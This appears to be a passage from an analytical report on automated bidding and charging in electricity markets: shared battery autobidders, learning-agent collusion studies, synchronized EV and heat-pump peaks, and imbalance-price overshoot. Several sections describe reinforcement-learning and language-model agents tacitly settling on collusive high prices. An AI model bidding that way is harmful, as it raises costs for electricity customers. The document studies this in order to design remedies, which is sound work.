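At λ = 0, the bidder considers only the owner's profit, and at λ = 1 it gives a dollar lost by a rival with the same provider as much weight as a dollar lost by the owner. If a change would earn the owner A$60 and cost those rivals A$100, a bidder that does not make the change behaves as if λ were at least 0.6. For the two batteries in the opening example, λ = 0 gives a price of €53, λ = 0.5 gives €63, and λ = 1 gives the joint-profit price of €70.

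Eschenbaum estimated λ, the weight on rivals' profits, by finding the value that best explained 46,677 changes to the energy bids of 19 batteries, 12 with Tesla and 7 with Fluence. The estimate depended on the provider's share of the battery capacity offered near the market price. At shares of 30–70%, it was 1 for Tesla, while for Fluence it was 0.74 at 30–40% and 1 above that. Below 30%, including rivals' profits explained almost nothing more than the owner's profit alone. Above 70%, too few auctions had more than one owner among the provider's customers to estimate λ. These shares exclude gas and hydro plants, and 30–70% corresponds to roughly 20–60% of installed battery capacity.

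A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, so rivals' losses might seem to explain a battery's restraint regardless of who supplied the rivals' software. To check this, Eschenbaum built 500 placebo groups from batteries that used other providers but were similar to the real group in number and capacity. None explained the bids as well as the real group did. For Fluence, the real group reduced the unexplained part of the bids by 9.7%, compared with an average of 2.1% for the placebo groups. For Tesla, the figures were 19.6% and 13.2%, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect also appears with batteries that don't use Tesla's software.

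He also tested whether the missed gains were visible only in hindsight. If so, they should be most common in bids submitted long before the auction. The effect was instead strongest in bids submitted less than 15 minutes ahead, when price forecasts are good, and disappeared in those submitted more than an hour ahead.

### How much the finding supports

Including same-provider profits explains only part of the batteries' restraint. It accounted for 6.5% to 28% of the missed profit (measured in squared dollars) that the owner's own interest could not explain, depending on the provider and its share.

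Battery wear is one possible explanation for the bids. Eschenbaum calculated the hidden cost per MWh that would explain them equally well. No cost was large enough in two of the four Tesla groups, but in the other two Tesla groups and the Fluence groups it ranged from A$8 to A$59. He considers most of these costs too high because they exceed A$11, but that benchmark is the numerical uncertainty in his estimate of the value of stored energy, not a measurement of wear. His lowest reported values suggest that his model includes only about A$1 per MWh for wear, while an owner with a strict warranty could easily count A$20. The placebo test answers this objection better, because an owner's wear costs don't depend on which software its neighbors use.

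Eschenbaum estimates the cost to electricity customers at A$5.5 million a year, and attributes A$3.1 million of it to Tesla's battery customers and A$2.4 million to Fluence's. For each affected auction, he took the bid change that would have been best for a single owner. These changes would have lowered the regional price by a median of A$1.28 per MWh and an average of A$2.70. With regional demand of 6,000 MW, for example, A$2.70 adds A$1,350 to the cost of a five-minute interval. Eschenbaum calls the estimate conservative because several batteries acting together could move the price further. But other firms might respond to a lower price by offering less, and his reruns don't account for this.

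In the cases where a change would have cost same-provider rivals more than it earned the owner, the owners together gave up about A$34,000 a year, an average of less than A$2,000 for each of 19 batteries. An owner could easily overlook a loss that small.

The test doesn't show what in the software would cause this. Fluence's description of Mosaic to the Australian regulator mentions no weight on other customers' profits, but a forecasting error could have the same effect as such a weight. Suppose batteries A and B always discharge equally because they share software, and the software learns from past data how A's output affects the price. Whenever A adds 1 MW, so does B, and the price falls by €2. If the software attributes the whole fall to A, it will hold back too much of A's output, and it will do the same with B. For the two batteries above, the result is 25 MW each and a price of €70,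 the same as if λ were 1. Each owner's software would be maximizing only that owner's profit, but with a wrong estimate of how the battery's output affects the price. Eschenbaum didn't test this explanation.

### Learning agents that settle into high prices

Research on separate learning agents began with simple simulated shops. Most of it uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The software keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds a number Q, which estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that situation. After every action, the software updates one cell:

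new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (profit + δ · highest Q in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the discount on future profit. The software usually chooses the action with the highest Q, but sometimes explores by choosing one at random. Exploration becomes rarer during training and eventually stops.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two Q-learning sellers, which could not communicate, chose repeatedly among 15 prices. Each saw only the two prices from the previous period, so its table of learned values had 225 rows, one for each possible pair of prices. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.93. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Algorithmic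 Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, and the price settled at about 1.78 on average. That is 0.67 on the collusion index researchers often use, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-profit price.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extended this research to batteries. In their simulation, a few independent learners bought and sold stored energy. The learners knew only past market prices and their own earnings, and were instructed only to maximize profit. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. According to Eschenbaum, Tesla Autobidder was the study's motivating example, but the learners were much simpler than a commercial autobidder.

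*Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition* (2024) reports a similar but weaker result for electric car charging. Two simulated charging hubs used neural networks to learn how to set prices, and their median collusion index was 0.45.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) is the closest study of a wholesale market. It models four power plants of 35 to 42 MW on a small grid, with no batteries. Each plant learned how steeply to raise its offers above its true cost, with a price cap of €4,000 per MWh. The plants trained over 100,000 auctions in each of 18 settings, which combined three levels of demand, three levels of difference between the plants' costs, and a grid with or without line limits. Prices were only modestly above cost-based levels without line limits, but much higher with them.

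High prices alone don't show collusion, because a plant behind a congested line can charge more without any help from its rivals. The researchers therefore chose three of the most suspicious settings and ran three tests on each:

- They forced one plant to bid for immediate profit and watched whether the others cut their offers, reduced its earnings and later returned to their old bids.
- They retrained the plants with little memory and almost no weight on future profit, which should make coordination harder.
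- They let each plant in turn switch to its most profitable bid, to see whether profits first rose and then fell below their original level.

The results supported collusion in both low-demand settings. None of the tests supported it with medium demand, where Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices to the line limits. But even in the low-demand settings, the retrained plants didn't consistently bid lower. Retraining only stopped them from responding when another plant broke away. Much of the high price in those settings must therefore also come from the grid.

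The training wasn't fully independent. Each plant bid using only its own history, but during training the component that evaluated its choices could use information about the whole market. This is closer to one provider training several customers' controllers together than to rival firms training their own.

### Learned punishment or poor exploration

Researchers disagree about what keeps these prices high. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, the rival lowered its price too, then both prices gradually rose again. They concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts this interpretation and proposes to detect and remove the punishments, on the theory that high prices cannot survive without them.

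Abada and Lambin suggest a simpler cause, that the agents explored too little. Suppose battery A's controller tries discharging 33 MW a few times early in training, when B is also experimenting and happens to discharge 60 MW. The price falls to €27 and A earns only €231 an hour. A's controller therefore rates 33 MW as bad and, once exploration stops, never tries it again. If both batteries have settled at 25 MW by then, A earns €1,250 an hour, although it would earn €1,386 at 33 MW. Both stay at 25 MW without either punishing the other.

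Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the two explanations by stopping all learning and examining the finished sellers. They found the same fall and recovery after an undercut in nearly all of the 1,024 pairs, but several results don't fit punishment:

- The rival also cut its price in 960 pairs when the other seller was forced to raise its price, which is an odd thing to punish.
- In 914 pairs, the prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the recovery would follow any disturbance.
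- The researchers paired each seller with a program that kept its price high until someone undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Of the trained sellers, 77% undercut it within four periods and lost the high price for good.
- When sellers from different training runs met, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

A one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues' explanation predicts. But a seller that planned the best possible series of prices against its partner would have gained 17.5% on average. Undercutting could therefore have been profitable despite the partner's response, but the sellers had never tried the plans that would have made it so.

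This is strong evidence about simple Q-learning, but it may not apply to other software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their behavior was stable, as in the original experiment, and the available gain fell to 10.4%. Larger neural networks may learn real punishments. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's low-demand settings, the response to a forced deviation disappeared when the plants' software had no memory and gave no weight to future profit, as one would expect of a learned punishment. But they didn't test whether the plants also responded to a forced price increase.

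The results also depend on details of the simulation. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the sellers 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the index fell to 0.23. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude at all. It adds that there is no evidence of firms widely using Q-learning to set prices. The same probably holds for grid batteries, most of which rely on fixed rules or conventional optimization.

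Customers pay too much under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If agents punish undercutting, removing their memory of rivals' past behavior should help. If they have never tried undercutting, they need more exploration or a better way to evaluate untested bids.

### Language model bidders

Language models don't need thousands of practice rounds, so they could reach high prices much sooner. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated a local market in which ten households with solar panels sold electricity to ten others. Buyers could always buy from the utility at 20 cents per kWh, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents. Buyers and sellers both used gpt-5-mini, with instructions to maximize their own household's gain over future rounds. Before each of 100 daily auctions, the model received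 its last ten bids and their results.

The price rose from about 14 cents to 18 cents per kWh and was still rising at the end. The increase cut a buyer's saving from 6 cents per kWh to 2 and raised a seller's gain from 4 cents to 8. Lotfi and colleagues explain that sellers kept asking for slightly more because buyers kept accepting, since even 18 cents was below the utility's price. Simple learning agents in the same market settled at about 16.5 cents.

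Lotfi and colleagues compare these prices with a Nash equilibrium of 15 cents. That benchmark is questionable because supply and demand were equal, so other prices could also be equilibria. If everyone bids the same price, whether 12 cents or 18, a seller who asks for more or a buyer who offers less loses the trade, so no one gains by changing. The experiment shows that the model bargained better as a seller than as a buyer, but not that the sellers colluded.

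Experiments outside electricity suggest that instructions affect how readily language models collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metals for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded sooner and more strongly when under pressure to make more profit. Running the sellers on different models instead of the same one did not always reduce collusion. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that some ways of deploying the models kept prices high even when the cheapest seller won every customer, while others brought prices down to roughly the equilibrium level. A battery owner who tells a language model only to "maximize profit" may therefore get high prices without asking for collusion.

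### Limiting a provider's share

The most direct remedy for shared software is to cap each provider's share of a region's batteries. A cap of 30% would require at least four providers in each region. Tesla would have to give up about half of its Queensland capacity, and some owners would have to switch to software that may earn them less.

Eschenbaum's threshold is too uncertain to justify a cap yet. It comes from less than a year of evening data on two providers and 19 batteries. It also applies to capacity offered near the market price, and that capacity changes from one auction to the next. Fluence's customers in New South Wales were in the 30–70% range in only 61% of evening intervals, compared with 98% for Tesla's in Queensland. A cap would have to be based on installed capacity, for which the equivalent threshold is nearer 20%, so each region would need at least five providers.

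An easier first step is to make owners register which autobidder they use. Regulators could then measure concentration by provider as well as by owner. In Queensland and Victoria, concentration among batteries is more than twice as high by provider as by owner. Registration would also show which of the "probable" links to Tesla are correct and let other researchers repeat Eschenbaum's test with better data.

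### Separating clients

A provider could also calculate each client's bids without using other clients' private data, such as their charge levels and contracts. An auditor can easily check this by running the software for one client's battery with and without that data. The bids should be identical. The auditor can also confirm that the software's objective includes only that client's profit.

Separating data would not stop bids from moving together, because the clients would still share forecasting methods and public data. Nor would it correct a wrong estimate of each battery's effect on the price. In A's own records, the price falls by €2 whenever its output rises by 1 MW, a figure that includes B's effect. To separate the two effects, the provider could vary each battery's output slightly and independently. If A usually discharges 33.3 MW, moving its output up or down by 5 MW at random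 costs it €25 an hour, or about 2% of its profit. The provider would then find that the price falls by only €1 for each megawatt that A adds.

In markets that publish bids, learning agents can rerun past auctions to calculate what a different bid would have earned, as Eschenbaum did. This is cheaper than trying the bid in the live market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a study by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted agents that evaluated untried prices in a similar way ended up at the competitive price. Agents that plan further ahead might behave differently.

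Owners could also break up coordination by changing or retraining their software, but the effect may not last. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs and let them continue learning, the extra profit from high prices fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. In a market with five-minute auctions, 20,000 periods take about ten weeks. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could prevent high prices by intervening during learning. This is simple in a simulation, but in practice the regulator would need access to companies' training systems.

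### Publishing less, or later

AEMO could withdraw the regional charge figures or publish them a day later. Bids would probably become less synchronized, but batteries would also have less information about when their energy is most needed. Losing that information would be a substantial drawback if the reform caused most of the improvement in arbitrage. There is also no evidence that the reform made software protect rivals' profits, because Eschenbaum estimated λ over the whole period rather than separately before and after it.

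Keeping charge levels secret would also favor the largest autobidder providers. An autobidder receives the charge level of every battery it runs, so Tesla would still have this information for more than half of the Queensland battery capacity whose provider is known. A small competitor would have it only for the few batteries it runs.

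## Scheduling many homes and cars without a shared peak

A common tariff can make thousands of separate home and car controllers draw power at the same moment, even without the shared software that may lead large batteries to bid alike. The wholesale market can usually supply that power, but the transformer and cables in a street may be too small to carry it.

### Why networks depend on diversity

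A home can draw 10 kW or more when the oven, the kettle and an electric shower run together. But a network company that sizes a transformer for 100 homes may allow only about 2 kW for each, because the homes rarely peak at the same time, which engineers call diversity.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, use a formula from 1964 for the capacity a transformer needs:

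capacity = Σ (q̄ᵢ + λ · Kᵢ · σᵢ)

Here q̄ᵢ is household i's average demand at busy times, and σᵢ measures how much its demand varies around that average. Kᵢ is the correlation between its variations and those of the whole group, and λ is a safety margin. Suppose 100 identical homes average 1.5 kW, with σ at 2 kW and λ at 2. If their demands vary independently, K is 1/√100, or 0.1, and they need a 190 kW transformer. If they all peak together, K is 1 and they need 550 kW to receive the same energy.

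An electric car raises σ because its charger draws more power than almost anything else in the house. A controller that minimizes the bill can also raise K, because its best plan is to charge at full power in the cheapest hours, which are the same for all neighbors who face the same prices.

A tiny price difference can make every car charge at once. Suppose each of 10,000 cars needs 14.8 kWh from a 7.4 kW charger, and electricity costs €0.100 per kWh from 2 to 4 a.m. and €0.101 in the two hours before. In the cheapest schedule, all the cars charge from 2 to 4 a.m. and draw 74 MW. Spreading the charging over all four hours would halve the peak and add less than a cent to each driver's bill. This is a specification failure because neither the objective nor the limits include the transformer.

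A shared forecast or default setting works the same way. If thousands of heat pumps rely on one forecast of frost at dawn, they may all start preheating at 4 a.m.

The end of a demand response event also synchronizes equipment. Suppose 10,000 heat pumps each draw 3 kW when running and run half the time, at random, so together they draw 15 MW. An aggregator switches them off from 17:00 to 19:00. By 19:00 every house is below its target temperature, so all the heat pumps start together and draw 30 MW. Replacing all the energy they missed would take two hours at this level, but they need slightly less time because a cooler house loses less heat.

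### Peaks in real data

Bailey and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta in 2023. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh charged at home in off-peak hours, mainly from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A second group let software schedule their charging, and a third received no incentive. Few of the cars shared a real transformer, so the researchers assigned every ten cars to an imaginary one and added typical household demand.

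In the group with the off-peak reward, overload outside off-peak hours fell by 70%, as intended, but off-peak overload rose by 133%, with a sharp jump after 10 p.m. Both periods cover 12 hours a day, so this implies that total overload rose by only about 10%. The highest peaks grew more, with the maximum demand on a transformer averaging 24% above that of the group without an incentive. The researchers gave tight capacity limits extra weight, so overloads were probably more common than on a typical street, but the 24% figure doesn't depend on those limits.

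Drivers chose the hours here, often with a timer in an app. Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026) reports that customers on such tariffs across the United States also generally schedule charging to start soon after the expensive period ends.

Hirth (2026), in *Smart charging without rebound peaks*, reviews six studies that used field experiments or meter data, including the one in Alberta. Five found a new peak:

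- In Denmark, 76% of the recorded overloads in one network company's area fell in the cheap night hours, with loads up to 50% above a transformer's rating.
- In a Dutch trial with 600 households, a network charge on consumption above 5 kW applied from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m. Drivers moved their charging to after 2 a.m., and in clusters of homes the new overloads outweighed the relief earlier in the evening.
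- In Flanders, lines that served many fast home chargers peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in winter.
- In Britain, researchers combined charging data from 96 homes with simulated networks. Once more than 30% of homes had an electric car, a peak at around 1 a.m. exceeded the evening one.

Danish network charges make it especially attractive to use electricity at night. *A Multi-Agent, Laxity-Based Aggregation Strategy for Cost-Effective Electric Vehicle Charging* (2025) gives one company's winter rates as 81 øre per kWh in the evening and 9 øre after midnight.

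Home batteries have produced a similar peak. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) describes a British trial with 708 battery installations in low-income households, on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. With the batteries, imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the previous evening peak.

Thermostats provide the best evidence on shared defaults. Lee and Zhang of Cornell University studied winter data from more than 2,200 homes in New York State, according to Nanowerk (2022). The smart thermostats in these homes let the house cool at night and reheat it before the household wakes. The average morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than in earlier estimates. Utility Dive reports that the paper attributed the difference to this reheating. Industrial News adds that most owners kept the factory settings.

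A fixed schedule was enough to cause this, without any learning software. The 40% figure comes from a comparison with other researchers' estimates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thermostats as a randomized trial would. Zhang expects the morning peak to become a problem for the grid as more homes switch to electric heating.

The evidence Hirth lists on peaks after a pause in charging comes from simulations. In a model of seven power lines in Maryland, cars stopped charging from 5 to 9 p.m. With half the cars enrolled, this lowered peaks by up to 12%. At high enrollment, the peak moved to the end of the pause, which raised the cost of upgrading transformers on one line.

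### Whether prices spread the load by themselves

Bailey and colleagues expect hourly prices to make the problem worse than a day-and-night tariff does, because they leave fewer cheap hours. Hirth disagrees, at least for large fleets. When millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise its price until another hour is just as cheap, and the charging spreads out. Of the 38 simulations in Hirth's review of car charging, 34 leave out this effect by treating prices as fixed.

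Hirth simulated 100 German homes on one transformer, half of which had a car that charged and discharged according to the hourly price. When the cars did not affect prices, the local peak rose by 260%, after adjusting for the extra electricity they used. When prices responded to the cars, the peak rose by 5%. In the paper on home batteries, the peak rose by 83% without responsive prices and fell by 6% with them.

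These results make the most alarming forecasts hard to defend, but they depend on cars being spread evenly across the country. Early buyers tend to live near each other, and when Hirth put the same number of cars on the local transformer but only a quarter as many nationally, the peak rose by 78%. With measured household consumption from Zurich, the rise was 41%. Without the adjustment for extra consumption, the 5% becomes about 25%, and the transformer has to carry the unadjusted load.

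The model also assumes that retailers predict their customers' response correctly and that households follow the predicted pattern. As Hirth explains, once several hours cost the same, nothing makes a controller choose the hour the retailer planned for it. If one hour is slightly cheaper, every battery shifts to that hour. The problem disappears if the retailer controls the batteries itself. Under a fixed night tariff, the first cheap hour stays cheap for the household no matter how many cars charge then, at least until the retailer changes the tariff. The peaks in Alberta and the British battery trial arose under tariffs of this kind, so they don't contradict Hirth's model.

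The share of homes that respond matters too. In *Prosumer Synchronisation Risk* (2026), a simulation of networks in Bern, time-varying tariffs flattened demand when 30% or 70% of customers adopted them. When all customers were on a day-and-night tariff, a new peak formed at the start of the cheap period. A pilot with a third of households could therefore look successful but be a poor guide to what happens when everyone joins.

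### Frequency dips when schedules change

Power stations also act together when they follow the same clock. Suppose demand in Europe falls steadily from 300 GW at 21:00 to 280 GW at 23:00. Generators sell the average for each hour, which is 295 GW and then 285 GW. Just before 22:00 there is a surplus of 5 GW, and just after it a shortage of 5 GW, so the frequency drops. With quarter-hour schedules, the mismatch would be 1.25 GW. Real power stations take minutes to change their output, so the change from surplus to shortage is more gradual.

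The minutes of the System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (2025) record that grid frequency dipped by about 100 mHz, to roughly 49.90 Hz, on 2 August 2025 and by 117 mHz, to roughly 49.88 Hz, on 1 December. The representative of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed such dips to market-driven ramps and said they were most common around 22:00. They come from scheduled steps in output, not from AI. He did not consider them critical, but a representative of power plant operators called deviations of 100 mHz unacceptable for large plants.

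Europe's day-ahead market switched from hourly to quarter-hour periods on 1 October 2025, which should have made the steps smaller. The plant operators' analysis found no change by December. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that frequency in continental Europe was more than 50 mHz from normal for 13,922 minutes in 2025, down from almost 15,000 in 2024. But only the last three months of 2025 had the shorter periods, so the improvement can't be attributed to them.

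The 10,000 cars are too few to cause such a dip. A million cars starting to charge within seconds of each other would add 7.4 GW of demand. That is more than twice the sudden loss that Europe's fastest reserves must cover, which is two nuclear units, or about 3 GW.

### National prices and local cables

An imbalance price can encourage behavior that helps the national grid but overloads a local transformer. Suppose the Netherlands has surplus electricity and the imbalance price is −€300 per MWh. Charging a 10 kW home battery for 15 minutes then earns its owner €0.75. If 50 such batteries charge at once on a 400 kW transformer that already supplies 150 kW to homes, their owners earn €37.50 in total and the load rises to 650 kW, 63% above the transformer's rating.

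*Enabling aggregators to deploy battery capacity for congestion management* (Walsh, 2025) describes this conflict at Frank Energie, a Dutch supplier that ran customers' batteries solely on the imbalance price. Local network companies can't predict how many batteries will respond, so they planned to ban this kind of trading at fixed hours. A ban protects the transformer only during those hours, and it also stops batteries where the cables have room.

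Walsh recommends local flexibility markets instead, in which the network company pays aggregators to change their plans where and when a cable is near its limit. The thesis ranks the options by judgment, without a simulation, and Walsh wrote it at Frank Energie before taking a job there. Paying for relief also brings back the baseline problem, because an aggregator could plan to charge at the congested hour and then sell its promise not to. The existing minimum bid is 1 MW, which would require 100 of these batteries behind the same bottleneck, so Walsh suggests lowering it.

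Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025), in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, tried to correct the price itself. Dutch operators had recorded unexpected peaks at several substations in 2023 and early 2024, some lasting hours. The paper suggests passive balancing as a possible cause, along with reserves that TenneT activates and inaccurate forecasts by market companies. The researchers simulated fleets of electric cars on a real network in the northern Netherlands, using a conventional optimizer that was given the times each car would be at home.

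Over a year, the fleets' response to imbalance prices overloaded the connection to the high-voltage grid for 86 hours. Under the proposal, the local network company warns of congestion two quarter-hours ahead, and only fleets in the affected area then lose the reward for passive balancing. This removed every overload in a three-day example, but over the full year it cut the overloaded hours by only 12–15%, to between 73 and 76. The fleets lost less than 2% of their profit.

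This change is easy to make but leaves most of the problem unsolved. An imbalance price applies only to departures from the schedule, so it can't correct a schedule that already has too many cars charging in the same cheap hour.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose the cheap period runs from midnight to 6 a.m. and each of the 10,000 cars needs two hours of charging.

| Rule | Fastest rise | Highest draw |
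|---|---|---|
| Every car starts at midnight | 74 MW at once | 74 MW |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 7.4 MW a minute | 74 MW |
| Random start between midnight and 4 a.m. | 0.3 MW a minute | 37 MW |
| Three tariff groups that start two hours apart | 25 MW at once | 25 MW |
| Central allocation | Set by the scheduler | About 25 MW |

Britain's smart charge point regulations of 2021 require a random delay of up to ten minutes, which needs no communication and barely inconveniences drivers. The delay protects the grid's frequency because a million cars would add 740 MW a minute instead of 7.4 GW at once, which gives slower reserves time to respond. The street's transformer remains unprotected because every car is charging after ten minutes.

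A random delay lowers the peak only if it spreads the starts over a longer time than the cars need to charge:

highest draw = full draw × charging time / spread of start times

Spreading two-hour charging sessions over four hours halves the load from 74 MW to 37 MW. A driver who leaves at 5 a.m. would need a narrower spread, so the charger needs the departure time as an input.

Staggered tariffs reduce the peak without randomness. In a South Australian simulation that Hirth cites, every home had an electric car and a tariff that became cheap at 1 a.m. This overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with 5 under a flat tariff, and staggered start times avoided the overloads. However, all the cars assigned the same start time still start at once, so each street needs a mix of start times. If the retailer assigns them by postcode, the city's peak falls but all the cars on one street start together.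 Mixing start times within a street would mean that neighbors pay different prices for the same hour.

A fee on each household's own peak gives its controller a reason to charge the car slowly. *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (2026) modeled this for 5.1 million residential customers in Sweden. Optimizing charging for the hourly price alone required 72% more transformer capacity, and adding the household fee cut this to 7%. Actual charging patterns, without optimization, required only 0.6% more. Small household peaks can still coincide. If 100 homes each draw 5 kW at 2 a.m., together they draw 500 kW. In networks with 21 to 150 customers, even with the fee, the share of customers behind an overloaded transformer was about 15 times as high as with actual charging. The paper recommends a fee on the combined peak of a group of homes, or prices that reflect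 the load on the local grid.

Local prices have mixed results. Hirth reports a field experiment in Utrecht in which public chargers responded to a three-level network charge that depended on the transformer's load, and congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time. The designers put a cap on charging at the cheap levels so that cars would not all wait for them. A poorly designed local price can give cars a second shared signal. In one German simulation, hourly energy prices raised the highest transformer load from 29% to 70% of its rating, and adding a varying network charge raised it to 91%.

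A hard limit at the transformer, like the filter that scales charging down, prevents the overload whatever the price is, but someone must still decide which cars wait. If the limit cuts every charger by the same share, a nurse who leaves at 5 a.m. loses as much power as a neighbor who works from home.

Under central allocation, software decides when each car charges. In Alberta, drivers entered their departure times and the software rotated charging among the ten cars on each imaginary transformer. Overload fell by 66% in the expensive hours, almost as much as with the off-peak reward, and did not rise in the cheap hours. Average maximum demand was 17% lower than in the group without an incentive. Drivers overrode the schedule in 44 of 5,743 cases.

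People were less willing to stay in the program than the override rate suggests. Of the 70 cars with central scheduling, 20 left the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 with the off-peak reward. Nine of the 20 were disconnected by a password problem with Tesla's system, which may explain most of the difference. The results held when Bailey and colleagues assumed the cars that left had gone back to ordinary charging.

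The Alberta software also controlled every car on its transformers. On a real street, three aggregators might control ten cars each without knowing the others' plans. The network company would have to divide the spare capacity between them. Otherwise, one aggregator could use all the transformer's spare capacity while the other two respect its limit. A scheduler also needs a fallback for lost connections. If thousands of chargers revert to starting at midnight when the server fails, that shared default brings back the 74 MW peak. Starting each car at a random time in the hours before its departure would avoid this.

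## Reacting to live prices without overshooting

A live imbalance price can make batteries act together at any minute of the day, unlike a night tariff, which makes cars charge together at an hour known in advance. The batteries' response then changes the price. Their controllers receive the new price a few minutes late, so they may react to conditions that no longer exist.

Suppose the grid is short by 200 MW and two 150 MW batteries follow the same published price. The price is high, so both discharge at full power. Their 300 MW turns the shortage into a surplus of 100 MW. This is an overshoot, a combined response larger than the imbalance it was meant to correct. A few minutes later the published price drops below zero, and both batteries switch to charging at full power. This 600 MW swing leaves the grid short by 500 MW, so the price rises and both batteries discharge again. With only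 one battery, the shortage would have fallen to 50 MW and stayed there.

### Capacity, delay, ramp rate and price jumps

A fleet can overshoot only if it is larger than the imbalance. The two batteries can overshoot a shortage of 200 MW but not one of 400 MW. As fleets grow, they can overshoot more imbalances.

The size of the overshoot also depends on the age of the data and on the ramp rate, the speed at which equipment changes its output. Suppose every controller keeps raising its output until the published data show that the shortage is over. Output continues to rise during the delay, so the surplus reaches

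ramp rate × delay

unless the batteries run into their maximum output first. The table shows the surplus after a 200 MW shortage, where a ramp rate of 20% means that a battery needs five minutes to reach full power.

| Fleet | Instant response | 20% a minute, data 2 minutes old | 20% a minute, data 5 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 600 MW | 400 MW | 240 MW | 400 MW |
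| 1,000 MW | 800 MW | 400 MW | 800 MW |

Slower ramping helps the larger fleets if the data are recent, but it doesn't help the two batteries in the example. They end the shortage after 3 minutes 20 seconds and reach full power at 5 minutes, before the surplus appears in the data.

Jumps in the price make the response more abrupt. In Belgium, the imbalance price stays at a neutral value while the imbalance is below 25 MW, because the grid operator doesn't want anyone to react. Just outside that range, the price can jump to that of the reserves in use. A controller with a fixed price threshold may therefore do nothing at 24 MW and run at full power at 26 MW.

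A gradual response can be stable. Suppose there is a 200 MW shortage, the price rises by €1 per MWh for every megawatt of shortage, and at each update the fleet sets its output to b megawatts for every €1 of that rise. If b is 0.5, the output goes from 0 to 100, 50, 75 and 62.5 MW, and settles near 67 MW. If b is 1.5, it goes from 0 to 300, −150 and 525 MW, and the swings grow until the batteries reach their limits. Each deviation from the equilibrium output is −b times the one before, so the swings die out only if b is below 1.

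Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter proved a more general condition in *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (2012), for consumers who pay the wholesale price as it changes. They divide the strength of consumers' response to the price by the strength of producers' response. If this ratio always stays below 1, the price settles. As the ratio rises, the price can become more volatile and eventually unstable. In the example above, producers add 1 MW for every €1, so the ratio is b. If a battery jumps to full power at a threshold price, the strength of its response at that price has no limit, so the condition does not guarantee that a fleet of such batteries will be stable.

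### A game between two battery owners

Owners could avoid an overshoot if they knew what the others were about to do. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) models what happens when they don't. A power station fails and leaves the grid short by 200 MW. Two companies, A and B, each have 150 MW of flexible equipment and decide once whether to respond. A company that responds alone gains g, but if both respond, each loses l. The table gives A's payoff first.

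| | B stays out | B responds |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0, 0 | 0, g |
| A responds | g, 0 | −l, −l |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, exactly one company responds and the grid doesn't overshoot. But each company would prefer to be the one that responds, and nothing tells them whose turn it is. In the remaining one, the mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. Each responds with the probability p that leaves the other indifferent between responding and staying out:

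(1 − p) · g − p · l = 0, so p = g / (g + l)

The grid overshoots when both respond, which happens with probability p².

Lips and Lens calculated g and l with a simulation of the frequency controls in the German grid. They varied the minute in which the companies respond, the ramp rate and the pricing rule. The German rule averages the cost of reserves over the quarter-hour, while the Dutch rule uses the most expensive reserve. The resulting probabilities of an overshoot at the mixed equilibrium are:

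| Response | German rule | Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 minute, at 400% a minute | 14% | 13% |
| After 1 minute, at 20% a minute | 22% | 19% |
| After 5 minutes, at 400% a minute | 38% | 25% |
| After 5 minutes, at 20% a minute | 45% | 28% |
| After 10 minutes, at 400% a minute | 49% | 35% |
| After 10 minutes, at 20% a minute | 50% | 50% |

In the worst German case, the possible gain g is 0.27 and the possible loss l is 0.11 on the study's scale. Each company responds 71% of the time, so both respond in half of the rounds, and on average neither earns anything. Late responses overshoot more often because the possible loss is small compared with the gain. The loss is probably small because the earlier minutes of shortage still count toward the price of the quarter-hour.

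A 50% overshoot rate is therefore the upper end of the mixed equilibrium, and companies may not end up at that equilibrium. Lips and Lens also simulated companies that learn over repeated rounds to favour whichever choice earned more, or would have earned more, in earlier rounds. When some randomness remained in the choices, the average overshoot rate was between 14% and 26%, depending on the case. When the companies always took the option they rated higher, the average was at most 0.5%, because one company usually settled into responding and the other into staying out.

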